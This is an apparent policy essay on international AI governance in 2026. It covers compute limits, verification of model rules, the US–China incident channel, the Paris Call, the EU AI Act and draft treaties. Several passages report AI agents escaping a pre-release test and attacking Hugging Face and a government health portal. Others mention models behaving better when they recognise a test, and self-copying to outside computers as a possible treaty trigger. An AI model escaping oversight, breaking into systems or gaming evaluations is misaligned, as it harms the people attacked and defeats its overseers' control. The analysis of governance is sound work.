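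A limit of 10²⁶ operations currently corresponds fairly well to what satellites can detect, because a site too small to notice would need more than nine months to exceed it. The correspondence would weaken as developers found more efficient algorithms. If the computation needed for a given model halved every year, then after three years 10,000 chips could train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today in 36 days.

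Governments could try to slow the discovery of better algorithms by banning certain kinds of research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they might check compliance with such a ban. Compliance is easier to check while researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas and few people can advance the frontier. Watching those people would become less useful if AI research were automated.

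Distributed training could undermine the limit sooner. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would have as much computing power as one site with 100,000, but each would use only about 5 MW, less than satellites can reliably detect. The sites would have to exchange updates over long distances, which slows training. Still, the possibility of distributed training is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for suspicious buildings.

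*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI during which countries keep acquiring chips. As the pause goes on and computing power grows, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other side less time to react after discovering the cheating. Gan finds that cheaper monitoring would keep an agreement workable for longer. Baker and colleagues expect verification to gain time for preparing defences, not to prevent violations indefinitely.

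### Rules about what a model does

Rules about a model's use or behaviour are harder to check than limits on training, partly because sixteen H200 chips, which fit in two ordinary servers, have enough memory to run a model with a trillion weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre, so that nobody can run the model anywhere else. This could work only if nobody has already downloaded the model.

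Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. They could compare hashes of the two, provided the chips reported them accurately. The test would still be imperfect, because inspectors would have to judge the model by its answers to a limited set of questions.

Suppose a rule forbids a model to help anyone make a biological weapon, and the model refuses in all 10,000 tests. Statistically, it could still comply with about 3 in every 10,000 similar requests. This estimate assumes that real users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. Before testing, two governments would also have to agree on the questions and on which answers count as help, whereas with a limit of 10²⁶ operations they can at least agree on what they are counting.

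## Agreements that ask governments and companies for less

Governments and companies have less reason to refuse an agreement that leaves them in charge of their own AI, and such an agreement needs less inspection. Since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, governments have announced several agreements of this kind. In most, members agree to share some information or support a principle. Researchers have drafted treaties that would require much more, but no government has signed one.

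### The US–China incident channel

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing used the usual term. Neither government defined an incident or gave a date for opening the channel.

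Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, and assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks they would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

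Neither country would give up much by joining, because each would decide what to report and neither would have to let foreigners into its laboratories. But a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia that an agent had broken into a government health portal. If it had been equally slow to tell Washington about a break-in at a Chinese bank, Washington would have had nothing to report to China during those weeks.

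A warning could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an escaped agent attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might assume that the US government had sent it, and a quick call could correct this. But a government behind a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, American officials might have to hand over the agent's logs, which could reveal how the model works. Triolo says how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

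More ambitious agreements seem unlikely for now. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He thinks China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

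### Humans in military decisions

In November the two presidents reached an understanding in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. The Straits Times reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as meaning both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The second, narrower version would allow an army to let software choose targets once an operation had begun.

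Even the broader version would allow an officer to approve 200 targets an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each. The officer would be involved every time, but could do little more than trust the machine. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

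Monitoring the understanding would be unusually hard because an inspector would need to see how orders move through a country's command systems, which armies protect more closely than almost anything else. It therefore depends on each side's own interest in keeping it, which both sides have because neither president wants software to start a war. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed, also without inspections, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officers and officials can cite such promises when they argue against automating a decision, but the promises do little to reassure a suspicious rival.

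### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments without leading AI companies have asked for more. In September, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb gathered support for a joint statement. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, says Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed by text message within ten minutes.

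They published the statement on 21 September. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it asks for three things:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, test models before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
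3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Call had 22 signatories at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By late November, 32 states and the Commission supported it, according to the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

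The United States, China, Britain, France and India were absent from the launch. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some of them may have wanted to lead their own initiatives. Britain preferred to work on standards through the G20, which it will chair in 2027, and France produced its own declaration in November. The United States stayed away on principle, as Trump told the UN the same week that he would reject any "globalist" scheme for controlling AI.

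Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). But the text is not binding, creates no agency and sets no capability threshold (Hindustan Times, 2026).

Most of the signatories use frontier AI but don't build it, so they were largely asking others to accept limits. This made the Call easy to sign, but it doesn't make the request insincere. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that the risks cross borders. An escaped agent can harm a country that has no say over the laboratory it escaped from.

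### The Paris and Bridgetown statements

France's declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on 9 November. It contains promises from AI companies as well as governments, unlike the Norwegian and Finnish text. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies among the first signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and all except France had already signed the September statement. Bessent joined the discussion by video, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

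The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. It proposes a common framework for evaluating models, with shared technical standards. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) summarises what each group promised to do:

- **Developers** will publish what they know about their models' capabilities and risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build mechanisms for interrupting the models.
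- **Governments** will create confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.
- **All signatories** will put the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a public repository and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents.

Developers will control the interruption mechanisms, which are off-switches, so a company can sign without giving any outsider the power to stop its models. The company also keeps some control over what the public learns, because somebody has to decide which results are sensitive, and the developer will often know the most about them.

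The declaration has gained supporters, though officials count them differently. Gill put them at 17 states and ten developers in late November. President Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders in a video message reported by dpa-AFX. The Élysée's statement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, offered her country's technical expertise but said states might monitor models in different ways.

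Two weeks after Paris, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Gill stressed that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted national approaches to work together and did not assume that one model would suit every country.

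Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* calls the closing statement a political appeal without firm funding and finds no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. It also reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, demanded the right to switch off the AI her country buys as a condition of the purchase. Proposals for central control usually give the off-switch to an overseer, but Mottley wanted each buyer to have one for its own territory. This would protect Barbados from a misbehaving model without giving anyone power over the country. It would not let Barbados stop a dangerous model running elsewhere or prevent the supplier from cutting off its access.

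### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has gone further, because its members had already agreed to be bound by common laws. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

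The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is half of Belfield's estimate of the operations used to train GPT-4. These duties are binding, unlike the code of practice that Meta refused to sign.

These powers show that states will sometimes grant a body above them access to information, a limited veto and something close to an off-switch. In return, EU governments vote on the laws, a common court can overrule the Commission, and their companies get access to a large market. The Commission is also not a rival that might one day use what it learns to fight them. Few EU countries have a frontier developer to protect, although France and Germany lobbied to weaken the rules on these models before the Act passed, according to Chatham House, a British research institute on international affairs.

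American developers did not consent in the same way. They must comply to sell in Europe, but they could leave the market. A recall in the EU would not stop people from using the same model in Texas, and the Act gives the Commission much less power over models that a company uses only inside its own laboratory. The Commission may also hesitate to use its powers. Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash among the reasons for the EU's recent shift from safety towards competitiveness.

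### A network instead of an overseer

Some proposals would extend cooperation without creating a body that gives orders. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the testing and reporting in the Norwegian and Finnish statement but doubts that the world needs a new central institution. He points out that no single body runs the internet. One organisation develops technical standards, another coordinates domain names, and regional registries manage the numbers that identify machines.

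Komaitis's closest precedent is computer security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet, and the response was disorganised. Countries, companies and networks then set up their own emergency teams, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST let those teams exchange information. Komaitis wants national AI institutes to work similarly. Each would test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims, and common standards would make a result from London comparable with one from Nairobi.

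Under this arrangement a government would share methods and findings but make its own decisions. It would also learn what a distant overseer might miss, such as how a model behaves in a local language. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica has suggested that governments begin with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, and work towards recognising one another's tests and certificates.

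Part of the network has existed since 2024, when ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, founded an international network of AI safety institutes. China was not a founding member. The Paris signatories want to build on the network's work. Komaitis recognises that distributed expertise can't change how concentrated the industry is. Internet emergency teams are effective because each can disconnect or repair its own machines, but an institute in Nairobi that finds a dangerous flaw in an American model has to persuade the American company or the US government to act.

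### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stronger arrangement. An international organisation would set minimum standards for AI regulation and certify the countries that met them. It would inspect each country's regulator and laws, but leave the regulator to inspect companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or to export chips and other important inputs to them.

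Governments already do something like this for air safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, and the US government can stop airlines from opening new routes to America if their home country's authority falls short. A state that accepts such an audit keeps its own inspectors and shows foreigners how it regulates, which reveals much less than letting them into its laboratories.

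Whether a government would join depends on how many others already have. Suppose certification would cost a country 3 a year in slower AI development, and its trade in AI-related goods is worth 20 a year. If staying out means losing its trade with certified countries, joining is cheaper once they account for more than 15 per cent of that trade. A country with a large AI industry might put the cost of certification at 12, and would hold out until certified countries accounted for 60 per cent. The founders therefore need to be big enough to bring in the reluctant countries, and the United States and China are the hardest to bring in.

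The trade limits would also be difficult to apply against the two leaders. The Netherlands, which signed both the September and the November statements, is home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American parts, so Washington has a say over who gets them. Most other members would themselves depend on American chips. Customs officers also couldn't tell from an imported car which model had helped to design it. Certification could spread rules that Washington and Beijing already accepted, but it looks less able to make them accept those rules.

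The proposal covers only civilian AI. This makes it easier to sign, but a government could avoid audits of its most dangerous project by giving it to the army.

### A treaty with a trigger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) suggests that governments that disagree about the danger of AI could still agree on what to do if it appears. It recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which developers training models above a set amount of computation would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

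Sceptical and worried governments could both sign such a treaty, for different reasons. Suppose each of two governments would lose 40 units from a pause but gain 5 from the treaty, because it reassures them about each other. The sceptical government sees a 5 per cent chance that the institutes will ever order a pause, so it expects to lose 2 and gain 5. The worried government sees a 50 per cent chance, so it expects to lose 20. It signs anyway, because it believes it would lose far more from the same danger without a pause.

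When the institutes order the pause, the sceptic, which signed because it thought a pause unlikely, faces the full loss of 40. It will withdraw unless the evidence has persuaded it or the penalty for leaving is more than 40. Whichever country is ahead at that moment has the most to lose by stopping, so the treaty postpones the commitment problem instead of solving it. But it gives governments time to agree on the evidence before they know whom a pause would hurt.

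It also matters who decides that the trigger has been met. If every member's own institute must agree, any government can block a pause by instructing its institute. If a majority is enough, members give foreigners a veto over their laboratories, which the strongest governments refuse to do. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers during a test, would leave less to argue about but might miss a danger nobody had listed.

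### MIRI's draft and the clause on information

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025 would require the most from its members. It would stop the largest training runs and set up a technical body to monitor chips, data centres and AI research. That body would collect detailed information about members' AI industries, and one clause would give the United States access to all of it.

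Other members would have good reason to object. Anything China reported to the technical body would also reach its main rival. Inspectors might keep a Chinese laboratory's secrets from the public and still pass them to Washington. Japan and the Netherlands would worry less about war than China would, but their chip-equipment makers compete with American companies. Under the IAEA's rules, by contrast, member states mostly receive the agency's conclusions and not the details of its inspections.

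The US government might reply that it would supply much of the intelligence the treaty relied on, and would not trust a body that hid information from it. It could add that American spies would learn much of this information anyway. This defence would be stronger if every member of the treaty's Executive Council had the same access, because China would then see what the United States reported.

If the United States and China could each see all of the other's AI facilities, the United States would reveal far more, because it has about five times as much AI computing power. American officials might consider that a bad bargain, but Chinese officials would consider a clause that gave access only to the United States unacceptable. Both governments could accept a body that told them only whether the other had broken the rules, but this would need checks that do not yet work reliably against a state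 determined to evade them.

A smaller country would see little difference between a clause that favoured one superpower and one that favoured two. It could ask for the same short verdicts that the superpowers received about each other. If Washington insisted on the underlying data instead, other governments would reasonably conclude that it wanted to gather intelligence as well as ensure safety.

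### Who has accepted what

The table orders these designs roughly by what members would give up, and shows who had accepted each by early December 2026.

| Design | What members give up | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridgetown appeal | Nothing yet; it asks them to start talks | No list of supporting states |
| Call for Control | Nothing binding; political support for tests, standards and shared reports | 32 states and the European Commission, by Gill's count |
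| US–China incident channel | Warnings about incidents they have still to define | The United States and China |
| US–China military understanding | The freedom to let AI alone start a major operation | The United States and China, according to Bessent |
| Paris Call | Some test results and access for evaluators, by voluntary promise | 17 states and ten developers, by Gill's count |
| Network of national institutes | Methods and findings | Ten founding members, including the United States |
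| EU AI Act | Documents, access to models, and the right to sell a dangerous model in the EU | The EU's 27 members; companies must comply to sell there |
| Certification of countries | Weaker rules at home, or else trade with certified countries | Nobody |
| Conditional treaty | The right to continue training after a trigger | Nobody |
| MIRI's draft | Detailed information, a veto over training, and control over where chips are | Nobody |

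The United States and China have accepted only arrangements in which they decide for themselves whether they are complying. No one outside the EU has accepted a foreign veto. Chatham House thinks both powers have structural reasons for this: the United States can regulate its own companies without an international agreement if it wants to, and China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its model weights and training. The draft treaties in the last rows would require both international regulation and this access.

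### What could bring governments to agree

**Market access** has already led companies to accept rules their own government dislikes. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code because they wanted to sell in Europe. At Bridgetown, Macron said that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, which is now voluntary, should be a condition of access to markets. The threat of losing access would probably work better on Google or Meta than on the US government, which could respond with tariffs or by withholding chips.

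The best precedent for trade limits is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members banned trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and later created a fund to help poorer members replace the chemicals. China and India joined after richer countries had promised the money. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes, so countries could stop using the chemicals without giving up refrigerators. But a government that believes superintelligence will determine who rules the world won't accept any substitute for it.

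**Reciprocity** matters most to China and the United States. The incident channel and the military understanding place the same obligations on both countries. FIIA, the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, considers reciprocal risk reduction a pragmatic starting point for the great powers. Dario Amodei made a similar suggestion to the Security Council in September, proposing to start with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. Reciprocity works well for promises that burden both sides about equally, but less well for inspections while one side has five times as many chips.

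**Shared benefits** appeal more to countries that have little AI of their own. Guterres has proposed a fund for building AI skills and capacity, starting with about $3 billion, though it has no named donors. Divided among the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries, this would come to about $22 million each, enough for a good testing institute or about 830 H200 chips at $27,000 each. The money could give a government a reason to adopt common tests, but it would not end that country's dependence on foreign models. It also would not persuade the US government to adopt them, because the US already has the skills and capacity the fund offers.

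### The months after the Hugging Face attack

Chatham House expects a durable system of AI governance to appear only after a crisis makes inaction clearly worse than cooperation. The attack on Hugging Face is a small test of this. If alarm changes governments' minds, then in the months after the attack governments should have made new commitments that referred to the danger, including some governments that had refused before.

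Within about four months of the July attack, governments had made new commitments in three multilateral declarations and two understandings between Washington and Beijing. The September statement mentions AI systems that had recently gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", and The Straits Times connected the statement to the attack.

The evidence that governments changed their minds after earlier refusals is weaker. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a mild declaration on AI, while China signed, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. In November 2026, an American cabinet member took part in the discussion, but the United States again did not sign, and this time China stayed out too. The United States did agree to exchange incident warnings with China, but it rejected global rules in November as firmly as it had in February.

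Other factors besides the attack also contributed. The UN General Assembly meets every September, and by then the heads of leading AI companies were publicly asking for a slower pace. Trump and Xi might have agreed on a channel without any attack. The Commission's power over frontier models, the strongest any outside body holds, began to apply three weeks after the attack only because a 2024 law had set the date. The alarm seems to have made governments more willing to share information, and it may have brought the declarations forward, but it did not persuade the United States or China to hand authority to anyone else.

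Earlier crises had similar first effects. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow the following June. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. Both crises were far more frightening than the theft of private data, so the 2026 attack cannot show what governments would do after an AI disaster that killed many people. They might accept inspectors, or blame each other and rush to build their own defences.

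### Whether modest agreements are too weak

Critics object that an agreement mild enough for the leading powers to sign will not stop them from building something dangerous. The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacks the means to enforce compliance. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, told cash.ch that negotiating a global agreement would take years, while companies carried on undisturbed. He wanted the EU and the United States to immediately enforce existing laws on AI and computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

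The agreements signed since the July attack would probably not have prevented it, even if they had all been in force. The agents escaped during a test before release, so a promise to test models before release would not have helped. OpenAI already had the power to shut its agents down, but it did not notice in time. An incident channel would have spread the news only after the damage was done. Better standards for monitoring tests might have helped OpenAI catch the agents earlier, but no signatory has agreed to any yet. Signing three declarations also risks making a government feel that it has dealt with the problem.

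Supporters reply that weak agreements help prepare for stronger ones. Before an inspectorate can start work, it needs trained testers, common definitions of an incident and officials in rival countries who know each other. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is an encouraging example. It has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation still built a monitoring network of about 300 stations, which has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced.

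Weak agreements have sometimes turned into strong ones. A 1985 convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in harmful chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol required them two years later. The Additional Protocol strengthened nuclear inspections in 1997, six years after inspectors learned how much Iraq had hidden from them. The Biological Weapons Convention, however, has stayed weak. It still has no inspectors after half a century, and it had no permanent staff until 2006, when it got three people.

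These few cases suggest that a modest agreement grows more easily if it has money and technical staff from the start, although governments may have funded the agreements they already meant to strengthen. By that standard, the 2026 agreements have started slowly. The Bridgetown fund has no named donors, the Paris Call has no timetable, and the incident channel needs reporting rules and technical staff in both countries. Each government could supply its own part without anyone else's consent. Washington, for instance, could require American developers to report escaped agents within a day without needing a foreign inspector.

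The weak point in the reply is that adding limits later takes time. The ozone negotiators needed two years to get from a framework to binding limits, even though the cause was known and the industry was small. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, governments that start with incident reports and hope to add limits later may have less time than the ozone negotiators had.
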